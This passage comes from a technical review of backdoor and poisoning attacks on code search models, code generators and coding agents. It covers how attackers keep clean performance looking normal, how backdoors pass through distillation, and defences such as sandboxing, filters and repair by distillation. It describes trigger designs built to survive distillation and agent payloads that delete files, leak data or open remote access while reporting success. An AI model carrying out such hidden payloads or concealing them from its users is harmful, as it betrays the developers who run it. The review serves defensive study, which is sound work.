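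Distillation is a natural fit for code search because a large collection of functions often contains several that answer the same query, and the ordinary training objective treats all but one as wrong. A teacher that scores a second good answer at 0.6 gives the student a more accurate target, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

Studies of harmless search models suggest that distillation can improve performance, but not reliably. Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers*, trained two small text search models on the scores of a much larger one. When they chose the candidate documents by matching words, distillation with a squared-error loss raised search quality by 1.8 points out of 100 for both small models. Training on the correct answers alone left it almost unchanged.

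With harder candidates selected by the teacher, however, one student gained only 0.6 points from the same kind of distillation, compared with 3.3 points from the correct answers. The other gained 2.3 points from each. Dubovikov and colleagues attribute the weak result to candidates with nearly identical teacher scores, for which a squared-error loss mostly teaches the student to make its scores more similar. Their teacher was also far larger than either student, an advantage BadCS lacks.

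There is similar evidence from code search. *SPENCER* (2025), a method for making code search more efficient, trains a student to copy its teacher's vectors. Adding the ordinary objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart, did not improve the student and may have made it worse. If the same holds for BadCS, part of its gain could come simply from dropping the ordinary objective. The comparison is loose, however, because BadCS copies scores rather than vectors.

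Some of the 0.49 and 0.46 points therefore probably come from distillation itself, though nobody can tell how much without the missing student. An attacker doesn't need to know, since the finished model performs well either way. The amount matters more to anyone trying to detect poisoning from a loss of quality. If distillation alone adds a point, a poisoned model could perform as well as an ordinary clean model but worse than a clean model distilled the same way.

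### The two defences

Qi and colleagues also tested two methods for finding poisoned examples in training data. One of them, spectral signatures, flags examples whose internal vectors stand out along a shared direction, because a common trigger tends to produce this pattern. It found between 5.50% and 28.85% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 12–14% of the clean ones. Averaged over all tests, it flagged 15% of poisoned examples and 13% of clean ones, which is little better than picking examples at random.

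Backdoor keyword identification hides one token at a time and measures how much the example's vector changes. A token with an unusually large effect may be part of a trigger. On renamed functions, this method found 71–100% of the poisoned examples and flagged fewer than 3% of the clean ones. On dead code, it found 80–100% in the Transformer and 29–60% in the recurrent network, but none in CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. A trigger spread over several tokens may still work when any one of them is hidden.

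The claim in the paper's abstract that existing defences are "not yet effective" against BadCS is too sweeping, given the results for renamed functions. A more basic problem is that both defences need the training data, which a model poisoner can keep private. The tests are relevant to a company that can inspect a contractor's data, but they don't show whether someone could detect BadCS from the finished model.

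### From ranking code to writing it

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four models, on one task and in two languages. All four models are small by current standards, and none generates code. A search model gives each snippet a single score, and moderate errors in the scores do no harm if the ranking stays the same. A generator chooses hundreds of tokens in sequence, and each choice affects the later ones, so one wrong token can break a program. It is therefore probably harder to keep a generator close to a clean teacher.

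Distillation may also be less necessary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using ordinary training with plenty of clean examples. The models weren't trained to copy a clean model, yet their average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of comparable clean fine-tunes. Individual results varied more, with shifts of up to 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. None of the four benchmarks tests coding, however, and the poisoned models in *Poison with Style* scored 6 to 8 points lower on coding problems than the original model.

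Hughes and colleagues then tried to hide the remaining traces by penalising the poisoned model when its outputs and part of its internal activity departed from those of a frozen clean model on clean inputs. The results depended heavily on the payload. When the payload was a negative tone, the attack worked on about 68% of triggered inputs and 3% of inputs without the trigger, excluding the largest of the four models they tested. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, average attack success was about 9% with the penalty and 39% without it. As in the image-captioning experiment, keeping the poisoned model close to the clean one could prevent the backdoor from forming.

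The penalty ruined a model with 8 billion weights. No backdoor formed, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell to about the level of guessing (25%, compared with about 78% for a clean fine-tune). Hughes and colleagues used training settings that had worked on smaller models, so different settings might have avoided the collapse. Even so, a method that preserved clean performance in small search models may not do so in a larger generator.

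In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) report some of the few figures on coding ability. They built language models with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a user fine-tunes them, and used a similar penalty to keep the models normal until then. On the HumanEval programming problems, a Llama model with 3 billion weights fell from 56.7 to 42.7, and Phi-2, another small model, fell from 54.3 to 48.2. A Llama model with 1 billion weights lost 0.7 points in one experiment and 3.6 in another. With only 164 problems, and without comparing results problem by problem, only the 14-point drop is clearly more than chance. The attack demands more of a model than an ordinary backdoor, because the hidden behaviour has to emerge from training that the attacker does not control. This may explain some of the loss, which the penalty did not prevent.

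## Clean performance in larger code models and coding agents

BadCS used distillation to keep small code search models performing normally. Attacks on larger models that write code, and on agents built from them, have mostly not used a clean teacher model. Whether performance suffers seems to depend on how much ordinary training accompanies the poisoned examples. Performance barely changes when these examples are a small part of a large clean dataset, but it can fall by several points when an attacker fine-tunes an already capable agent on a small dataset.

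### A small share of poison

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, poisoned the training data of CodeGen models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion weights. They wanted the models to suggest insecure code in files containing text typical of a chosen group of developers. Poisoned examples made up 2% of the training data in most attacks and 10% in one, and they used no distillation. They compared each poisoned model with one fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. This isolates the effect of the poison better than Tran and colleagues' comparison with the original model.

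Rubel and colleagues measured clean performance with HumanEval and with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts real code. If the model gives the $i$-th of $n$ real tokens a probability $p_i$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 3.52 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.52 equally likely tokens. The table gives the range across the poisoned models of each size.

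| Model size | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, poisoned | pass@1, clean | pass@1, poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 3.52 | 3.52 | 5.5% | 5.1–5.4% | 1–68% |
| 2 billion | 2.87 | 2.87–2.88 | 9.2% | 8.8–9.3% | 2–77% |
| 6 billion | 2.77 | 2.76–2.77 | 11.6% | 11.9–12.6% | 12–73% |

Poisoning did not consistently lower HumanEval scores. All ten of the smallest poisoned models scored slightly below their clean counterpart, and all four of the largest scored slightly above theirs. Some of the backdoors hardly worked, so those models' scores can't show how a working backdoor affects clean performance. The most informative case is the 6-billion-parameter model with 73% attack success, which still scored 12.0% on HumanEval.

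Both measures are averages, so they can hide damage in a narrow area. Rubel and colleagues suspect that suggestions became worse in code that relies heavily on the functions they targeted. If such code accounted for one token in 1,000, and the smallest model's probability for the right token there fell to about a third of what it was, the model's perplexity would rise only from 3.520 to 3.524.

Poisoning is likely to reduce clean performance only slightly in this setting. With 2% poison, clean examples still carry 98% of the weight in ordinary training, and a poisoned file is mostly normal code that the model can learn from. The trigger is also part of the model's input, so the model can learn one response for files that contain it and another for the rest. The conflict was more direct for the search models in BadCS, because the ordinary objective counted a poisoned snippet as a wrong answer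 to the clean query. A large generator probably also has enough spare capacity to learn one rare exception.

Attackers may need to poison much less than 2% of the data. Wang and colleagues backdoored small code summarisers with 20 poisoned examples in 300,000, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that a small number of poisoned examples can also be enough for agents.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed such a backdoor through the whole training of an agent. They trained language models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights from scratch on web text, where poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the total, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. Before agent training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against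 58.3% for the clean model. After agent training, the poisoned models wrote exactly the right command in 11.5% of test cases, against 11.9% for the clean model.

The largest model produced the payload on 92.7% of prompts with a trigger that can occur naturally in a victim's files. This measure is more lenient than the usual attack success rate, because it counts a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. An average single-attempt rate as low as 8% could give the same result. Even so, the clean models never produced the payload, and the poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor.

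### Poisoning an agent that is already capable

The attacker in that study only places documents on the web. In *Kerkoporta*, a November 2026 study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it. This attacker chooses the data and the training method but cannot control who downloads the model or how they run it.

Users run such a model inside a harness, the program that shows it files and carries out its tool calls. The researchers poisoned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, both small enough for people to run on their own machines. They tested both models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) with payloads that deleted the user's working files, leaked their commands or gave the attacker remote access.

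The paper's main result is an attack success rate of 96.2% in trials where the model encountered the trigger. Those trials covered only five projects, all absent from the training data. Success depended on the harness. In a separate comparison on the same five projects, the 4B model's average rate was 97.0% in Claude Code (the harness its training examples came from), 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. Almost every condition had zero false activations.

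These backdoors needed much more poisoned data than the earlier ones. With up to 10 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the attack sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on unfamiliar projects. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the training data.

Clean performance also fell at first. The table shows average scores on two agent benchmarks. TerminalBench-Lite consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues in Python projects for an agent to fix. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, introduced the backdoor. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted tasks itself and a program scored the results.

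| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | |
| 4B, after supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | |
| 9B, after supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

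The smaller model recovered well, ending above the original on one benchmark and 2 points below it on the other, a gap that could easily be chance. The larger 9B model recovered almost nothing in the table, so the paper's claim that reinforcement learning restores "most or all" of the loss depends on excluding runs that exceeded the time limit. Excluding them raises the 9B model's final TerminalBench-Lite score from 36.5 to 57.8, against 51.3 for the original, but an increase that large means more than a third of the runs timed out. A user would count those as failures and would have good reason to keep the original 9B model.

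The poisoned models here learned from worked examples written by a much larger model from the same family, whereas BadCS penalizes the poisoned model for departing from a clean copy of itself. This form of distillation did not prevent the loss of clean performance and may have caused some of it, since the researchers suspect that imitating the teacher's longer reasoning led to the extra timeouts. They didn't test a penalty like BadCS's, so it is unknown whether that would have worked better.

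Reinforcement learning left the backdoor almost unchanged, probably because its tasks did not contain the trigger, so training did not push the model to unlearn the response. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found a similar pattern when an unsuspecting developer trains a poisoned model further. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data cut attack success from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Later reinforcement learning mostly preserved what was left of the backdoor.

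### Clean fine-tuning can lower the score too

*Kerkoporta* compares the models before and after poisoning and attributes any loss of performance to the attack, but this comparison also includes the effect of fine-tuning itself. The researchers did not put a clean model through the same two stages, and such a model might have lost just as much. Their own paper cites evidence that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowers performance by "roughly five points".

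*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training command-line agents with reinforcement learning. A smaller experiment in the paper tested supervised fine-tuning on two clean datasets, one much larger than the other. The table gives average scores with their standard errors.

| Model and training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, original | 41.9 ± 2.7 | 16.1 ± 3.7 |
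| Qwen 3.5 9B, smaller dataset | 35.5 ± 4.5 | 15.0 ± 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, larger dataset | 31.3 ± 3.5 | 16.9 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B, original | 7.3 ± 1.0 | 1.1 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B, smaller dataset | 11.5 ± 0.1 | 6.0 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B, larger dataset | 16.4 ± 2.3 | 7.9 ± 3.3 |

"Roughly five points" is a loose summary of these results. The newer model lost 6.4 or 10.6 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on the other, and only the 10.6-point drop is clearly larger than chance would explain. The older model improved with the same data. Ivison and colleagues think the newer model was already strong and the models that generated much of the training data were too weak to improve it. Fine-tuning a capable model on another model's output can therefore make it worse even when the data isn't poisoned.

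In their main experiment, a much longer run of reinforcement learning than the one in *Kerkoporta*, on clean tasks, raised the 9B model from 49.4 to 65.6 on Terminal-Bench Lite. So even if a poisoned model recovers enough during reinforcement learning to beat the original, it might still be well behind a clean model with the same training.

### What a score can tell an evaluator

A drop in performance is weak evidence of poisoning because clean fine-tunes often show one too. As a hypothetical example, suppose one community fine-tune in 1,000 is poisoned, and a five-point drop occurs in 50% of poisoned models and 40% of clean ones. A drop would then raise the probability of poisoning from 0.100% to 0.125%, and the absence of one would lower it to 0.083%. An attacker can remove even this small difference by training until the score looks normal.

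Poisoning can raise or lower a model's benchmark score. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a software-engineering benchmark before poisoning and 6.7% afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0% to 4.3%, most likely because the data that planted the backdoor also taught it to work as an agent. An evaluator who relied on these scores would have rejected the larger poisoned model but preferred the smaller one to its clean original.

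Test conditions can affect a model's benchmark score more than poisoning does. Ivison and colleagues found that the same unmodified 9B model scored between 29.0 and 49.4 on Terminal-Bench Lite, depending on the harness. If a fine-tuned model's advertised score and the original model's score come from different sources, the gap between them may therefore reflect a difference in harnesses. Running both models in the same harness with the same time limit avoids this problem.

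The benchmark also has to suit the model's intended use. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten open models' benchmark scores before agent training with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.830 for a test of code completion within a project and −0.394 for HumanEval. With only ten pairs, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but HumanEval clearly wasn't a good predictor of agent performance. An attack that leaves a model's HumanEval score unchanged could still make it a much worse agent.

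### When the payload is an action

An insecure suggestion does no harm until a programmer accepts it, it passes review and someone exploits the resulting program. An unsupervised agent skips these steps because the harness runs each tool call as soon as the model produces it. Unlike a weak encryption setting, which endangers the people who use the finished software, a malicious command first endangers the developer's own files, passwords and machine.

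Agents also give the attacker more ways to deliver the trigger. A completion model's input is mostly the code around the programmer's cursor, but an agent reads web pages, search results and files written by strangers. In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger reached the model through the results of its tool calls, while the user's request was ordinary. Some payloads ran alongside the user's task, so the agent could finish the task and report success without mentioning the payload.

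The attacker does not have to choose the damage in advance either. The payload in Hu and colleagues' study fetched a program from the attacker's server and ran it, so an attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model.

Low success rates are more serious under these conditions. A backdoor that deletes files or steals a password may need to work only once. If a backdoor works on 7% of encounters with its trigger, as in the 30-billion-weight model after clean fine-tuning, and the encounters are independent, it has a $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52%, chance of working at least once in ten encounters.

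Malicious actions are easier to distinguish from a clean model's behaviour than insecure code is, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Clean models often write insecure code, so a single insecure suggestion is weak evidence of poisoning. But clean models rarely have any reason to contact an unknown server during a documentation task. An organisation that records and reviews its agents' commands would therefore have much stronger evidence from one such connection than from one weak encryption setting.

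### What limited permissions still prevent

A poisoned model can only request actions, which the harness and the operating system then allow or block. The damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the user's. *Kerkoporta* and Hu and colleagues both recommend granting only the permissions a task needs and running agents in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Hu and colleagues also suggest lists of approved actions, human confirmation of risky actions and automatic screening of commands before they run.

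These limits would contain much of the harm in the three *Kerkoporta* payloads. If the agent works on a disposable copy of a project and deletes every file, the user loses only that session's work. If the sandbox holds no passwords and can reach only a few approved addresses, the agent has little to steal and few places to send it. The same network restrictions can block remote access. These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger or suspects the model, and they also help against accidental errors and malicious instructions hidden in files.

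The protection is weaker when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. A coding agent usually needs permission to run tests and install packages, and both can execute arbitrary programs. An approved website may accept uploads. Human confirmation depends on people reading each request, and many developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment accepted insecure code after checking little more than whether it worked.

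A sandbox also cannot stop an agent from writing vulnerable code into the project it is editing. That code leaves the sandbox with the finished work, so review and security testing still have to catch it. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of payload particularly concerning. Their backdoor reproduced a fixed command, and they leave open whether a backdoor that tailors a subtle flaw to each project would survive clean training equally well.

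## Distillation that spreads or removes backdoors

In BadCS, the attacker uses distillation to train the backdoored model to copy a clean one, so that it still performs well at code search. A developer who wants a smaller model may also distil a stranger's published model without knowing that it is poisoned. Someone who has a poisoned model may use distillation to remove the backdoor.

| Who runs the distillation | Teacher | Student | Purpose |
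|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, as in BadCS | Clean model | Model that the attacker is poisoning | Keep clean performance normal |
| Victim | Poisoned model | The victim's own model, usually smaller | Get a cheaper model |
| Defender | Clean model, or the poisoned model on inputs without the trigger | Poisoned model | Remove the backdoor |

One person can fit two rows of the table. For example, a developer might distil a downloaded model into a student but discard any predictions that look tampered with, because they don't fully trust the model. Their teacher and student match the victim's row, while the filtering is a defence. The table therefore describes roles and can't be used to predict whether the student ends up with the backdoor, which depends mostly on which of the teacher's outputs the student copies.

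### Why many backdoors fail to reach the student

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a victim who distills a poisoned model also copies its backdoor. Their teachers were six poisoned versions of Llama 2, a general language model, in which the trigger was meant to elicit answers to harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. They trained a clean Llama 2 to match each teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The attack success rate in the students never exceeded 5.7%. The trigger did not raise the rate of harmful answers in three of the six students, and it added at most 3 percentage points in the others.

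They argue that the triggers were too rare. Attackers choose unusual words to avoid false activations, and these words appeared in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions. Without the trigger, a poisoned teacher behaves much like a clean one, so the student has almost nothing harmful to copy.

Five of the six teachers provide only weak evidence that distillation removes backdoors, because their attack success rates were just 10–37%, and a backdoor that barely works in the teacher is unlikely to work better in the student. The sixth provides stronger evidence, because attack success fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

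A later study, *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), supports the explanation. It distilled poisoned teachers from three model families, using a rare string as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the payload. When none of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger, the students responded to it no more than to other odd strings. The smallest student still learned almost nothing when 60 prompts ended with the trigger, but it refused on 95% of triggered inputs when 150 did.

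### Why De Muri and colleagues call this false reassurance

The six backdoors that failed to transfer had not been designed to do so. De Muri and colleagues argue that an attacker who publishes a capable model can expect people to distil it, and can guess which public datasets they will use. They built triggers from words that are common in such data but seldom occur together. The full trigger stays rare, so the teacher seldom produces the payload during distillation, but each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the payload.

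With these triggers, students produced the payload on up to roughly 60% of triggered inputs. The attack often worked even when the victim used a different dataset than the attacker expected, though usually less well. Students distilled on a dataset of coding instructions had an attack success rate of 9% when the attacker had prepared only for Alpaca, which is about how often students with a clean teacher gave harmful answers. The rate was 37% when the attacker had also prepared for the coding data. The payloads were harmful answers and replies in French, so these figures do not show that a student would inherit a habit of writing unsafe code.

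Some of the inherited backdoors were also easy to notice. One Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% of requests without it, so its developer could have caught the problem with an ordinary safety test.

An earlier study of image models, *INK* (2023), found that a backdoor activated by natural image features was about as successful in the student as in the teacher, or more so. In *Taught Well Learned Ill* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues hid backdoors in deep neural networks of the kind that developers compress for small devices. The backdoors were dormant in the teacher and became active in the student.

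### Copying text and copying probabilities

A student can learn from the text a teacher generates or from the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose the lighthouse model gives the first token of its fair-weather comment a probability of 0.60 when a file mentions a lighthouse, 0.05 when it mentions a harbour and 0.02 for most other files. If the teacher always generates its most likely token, its text for the harbour files never contains the payload. A student that matches the probabilities is still trained slightly towards the payload on each of those files.

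In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on general language models with up to 4 billion weights. They used De Muri and colleagues' trigger design, with a refusal as the payload. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary instructions refused 0–3% of triggered prompts, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same kind of instructions refused 19–85.5%. A victim who can only buy text from a model's provider is therefore safer from this kind of backdoor than one who downloads the weights and can read every probability.

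Training on the teacher's text is much less safe when the distillation prompts contain the full trigger, because the teacher then writes the payload into the student's training data. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of the prompts and compared four methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on the teacher's text gave an attack success rate of 56.7%. Two methods that matched the teacher's probabilities on fixed answers gave 53.3% and 61.7%, so matching probabilities made little difference here.

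The fourth method, on-policy distillation, had an attack success rate of 89.2%. In this increasingly popular technique, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. When only 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, attack success still ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four teacher-student pairs. The backdoor also transferred when the researchers removed every harmful answer the student had written, so screening the training text for harmful content wouldn't have stopped it.

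For this attack to work, triggered prompts have to reach the victim's data. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a dataset alongside the model. They measured what the student learns from such a prompt by comparing the teacher's probability for a token $v$ with the trigger, $q_T(v)$, and without it, $q_C(v)$:

$$\delta(v) = \ln\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)}.$$

For the lighthouse example, this difference is $\ln(0.60/0.02)$, or about 3.4, a strong push towards the payload. To test whether the difference transfers the backdoor to the student, the researchers averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for triggered and untriggered versions of each prompt and trained the student on the average. The trigger then had almost no effect on the student.

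### A filter for an untrusted teacher

The same measurement led to a defence for the developer who appears in two rows of the table. Fu and colleagues' filter first uses a language model to replace uncommon words in a prompt with synonyms. The teacher then predicts each next token twice, once for the original prompt and once for the reworded one. If the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the student copies the prediction for the reworded prompt.

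The filter reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0% and false activations from 15.8% to 5.0%. Four existing defences left attack success at 30.8–55.0%. The developer doesn't need a clean teacher, but does need access to the teacher's probabilities and a way to reword inputs so that the trigger disappears. Rewording could plausibly remove a rare word, but it wouldn't help against a trigger such as the code formatting in *Poison with Style*, which has no synonym. If the filter's threshold is too strict, the student also gets worse at ordinary tasks, because harmless changes in wording alter the teacher's predictions too.

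### The student's backdoor can differ from the teacher's

A test that detects a backdoor in the teacher may miss it in the student. Sumit and colleagues trained one group of Gemma teachers with the trigger always at the end of the prompt. When the trigger was in the middle instead, these teachers still responded to it on 44–89% of inputs, but their students did so on only 10–14%. The students still responded on 85–88% of inputs when the trigger was at the end. An auditor who tested only the middle position could wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

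Other students responded to a wider range of strings than their teachers did. When the trigger's position varied in training, Gemma students refused 26% of inputs containing an unrelated odd string, compared with 14% for their teachers.

A backdoor in a distilled model may come from the training data rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained some students without a teacher, using human-written answers for ordinary prompts and the refusal for the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students trained this way refused 87–93% of triggered inputs, learning the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students. A backdoor in a distilled model is therefore weak evidence that its teacher was poisoned, at least if someone else supplied the prompts and answers. Training a comparison student without the teacher can help an investigator tell the two sources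 apart.

### Insecure code that passes to the student

The closest evidence on code comes from Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They poisoned part of the training data of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, then distilled it into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. One payload made programs that generate passwords use predictable random numbers, and the other made programs import an unverified library.

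| Payload | Poisoned teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Unverified library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

When the teacher was poisoned, the student produced each payload more often than the teacher did. De Muri and colleagues found the opposite for rare triggers. Clean teachers and their students never produced either payload.

The attacks had no trigger phrase. The password payload was tied to an ordinary programming task, so any distillation prompt that asked for a password generator could elicit it. Schuster and colleagues' untargeted attack on code completion was similarly triggered wherever a programmer had to choose an encryption setting. Such a backdoor would probably pass to a student whenever the distillation data includes the kind of code that triggers it. The students in De Muri and colleagues' first experiment were protected because the trigger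 was rare, which is not the case here.

Chaudhari and colleagues studied a data poisoning attack and provide reasonable evidence that a student model can inherit a tendency to write insecure code. They did not test a code model with a backdoor that depends on a separate trigger.

### Repair with a small clean teacher

A defender's simplest option is to train the poisoned model to imitate one that lacks the backdoor. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called W2SDefense. The defender downloads a small model from a trusted source and fully fine-tunes it on clean, labelled data for the task. This model is then the teacher and the large poisoned model is the student, on which the defender trains only a LoRA adapter.

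The student's training objective has three parts, which reward correct labels, output probabilities that match the teacher's, and final internal vectors close to the teacher's. The trigger never appears in this training, so nothing directly teaches the student to ignore it. The method probably works because copying the teacher's internal vectors rearranges the features the backdoor relies on.

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 93–100% in three large language models tested on film reviews with a rare string as the trigger. W2SDefense reduced attack success to 2–7% with almost no change in accuracy. When the trigger was a sentence, W2SDefense left attack success at 10–11%, and one model lost 2.3 points of accuracy.

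Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) got weaker results from W2SDefense when they used it as a baseline in *BeDKD*. On a smaller model, average attack success across six attacks after the repair was 27% on film reviews, 18% on offensive language and 3% on news articles. They were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of W2SDefense.

### Repair with the poisoned model as teacher

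A defender without a clean teacher can use the poisoned model itself as the teacher, since it behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. But ordinary distillation isn't enough to remove the backdoor. When Wu and colleagues tried it on BERT, a small text model, average attack success was still 92.91%. The student in their method starts as a copy of the poisoned model, and training on clean examples does little to change how it responds to the trigger.

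BeDKD solves this by also showing poisoned examples to the student. To find them, the defender copies the poisoned model and trains the copy on a few clean examples with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets the ordinary task but largely keeps the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on the original training data. If they still agree on an example, it probably contains the trigger.

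In the second stage, a frozen poisoned model is the teacher and another copy of it is the student. For each example, the loss combines the error on the label with the student's distance from the teacher:

$$\ell = \lambda\,\ell_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{teacher}}.$$

Training alternates between minimising $\ell$ on clean examples and maximising it on suspected poisoned ones. The first step preserves the student's ordinary skill, and the second pushes the student away from both the attacker's label and the teacher's response. Across six attacks on a film review classifier, average attack success fell from 95.95% to 1.79%, while accuracy stayed at about 90%.

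BeDKD worked best with 320 clean examples per class and only 32 suspected poisoned ones. The larger obstacle is that it needs the poisoned training data, as do the two defences tested against BadCS.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) presents UNMASK, a defence that needs no training data from the attacker. Diffusion language models start with a fully masked answer and fill in many tokens in parallel, instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK first locates the trigger in a suspicious prompt. It then freezes a copy of the poisoned model as the teacher and trains a second copy as the student.

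For each clean prompt $x$, the teacher sees only $x$. The student sees $x$ and also $x+\tau$, the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and has to give the teacher's clean prediction both times. If $t$ and $s$ are the teacher's and student's predictions, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the loss is

$$D\big(t(x),\,s(x+\tau)\big) + \beta\,D\big(t(x),\,s(x)\big).$$

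Suppose that at one position the teacher gives ordinary code a probability of 0.99 and the payload 0.01, while the student, seeing the trigger, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The first term is then about 2.91, and the second starts at zero because the two models are initially identical. Early training therefore acts almost entirely on the response to the trigger, and the second term grows only if the student's ordinary behaviour drifts.

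Wang and colleagues tested 40 poisoned models and reported the results in twelve groups. Mean attack success fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Mean quality on clean prompts, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Quality changed more in some groups, falling from 3.76 to 3.38 in one and rising from 3.88 to 4.14 in another. The defender needs the model's weights, 512 clean prompts without answers and a correctly located trigger. If the search picks the wrong word, the first term trains the student to ignore a harmless word.

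### How much carries over to code models

W2SDefense's main results and all of BeDKD's are for text classification, where the model chooses from a short list of labels. UNMASK's tests are closer to code generation because they included two models that inserted malicious code when the trigger appeared. Attack success fell from 1.00 and 0.97 to 0.00, while the judge's scores for clean quality changed from 2.84 to 2.76 in one model and from 3.44 to 3.49 in the other. These scores are a poor substitute for unit tests, so it is uncertain whether the repaired models would keep their pass@1.

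UNMASK's search for the trigger relies on the diffusion model's ability to fill in any position, so it doesn't carry over directly to most code models, which write from left to right. The repair step doesn't obviously depend on that ability. If the trigger were known from another source, a defender could in principle still compare teacher and student token by token, but the reported experiments don't test this.

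Self-distillation is harder to use against natural triggers because it needs a version of the prompt on which the poisoned teacher behaves well. If the trigger is a rare word, the defender can produce that version by deleting the word. But when the trigger is the need to choose an encryption mode, deleting it also removes the task, so the teacher provides no safe answer for the student to copy.

A clean teacher avoids that difficulty, but it has to be good at the same task. A small model can classify film reviews nearly as well as a large one, but it usually writes much worse code. The open-weight model that the attacker fine-tuned would be a stronger teacher, though copying it too closely could erase the useful effects of fine-tuning along with the backdoor. A defender who already has a clean model of similar quality may do better to use that model instead.

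## Detecting and repairing a poisoned code model

Distillation can remove a backdoor, but someone first has to suspect that the model is poisoned. How a defender can check for a backdoor depends on what they have access to.

| What the defender holds | Typical defender | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer who trains the model | Whether some examples carry a trigger |
| Weights and clean reference models | Auditor of a community fine-tune | What the fine-tuning changed |
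| Weights alone | User who downloaded the model | How the network reacts to possible triggers |
| Outputs alone | Customer of a hosted service | Whether the same suspicious output keeps returning |

### Why data filters don't help with a finished model

Spectral signatures and similar defences flag suspicious examples in a training set. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, call them pre-training defences, because a developer uses them to remove poisoned examples before training. Someone who receives only a model can't use them without the training set. Even a defender who has the data would have to train a new model on the remaining examples, because deleting the poisoned ones doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained.

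Asking the publisher for the training data is little help against a model poisoner, who can hand over a clean dataset. The weight file does not prove that the model was trained on that dataset. The defender could repeat the training on it, but the resulting clean model would make the suspect one unnecessary.

### Reading a trigger from the weight change

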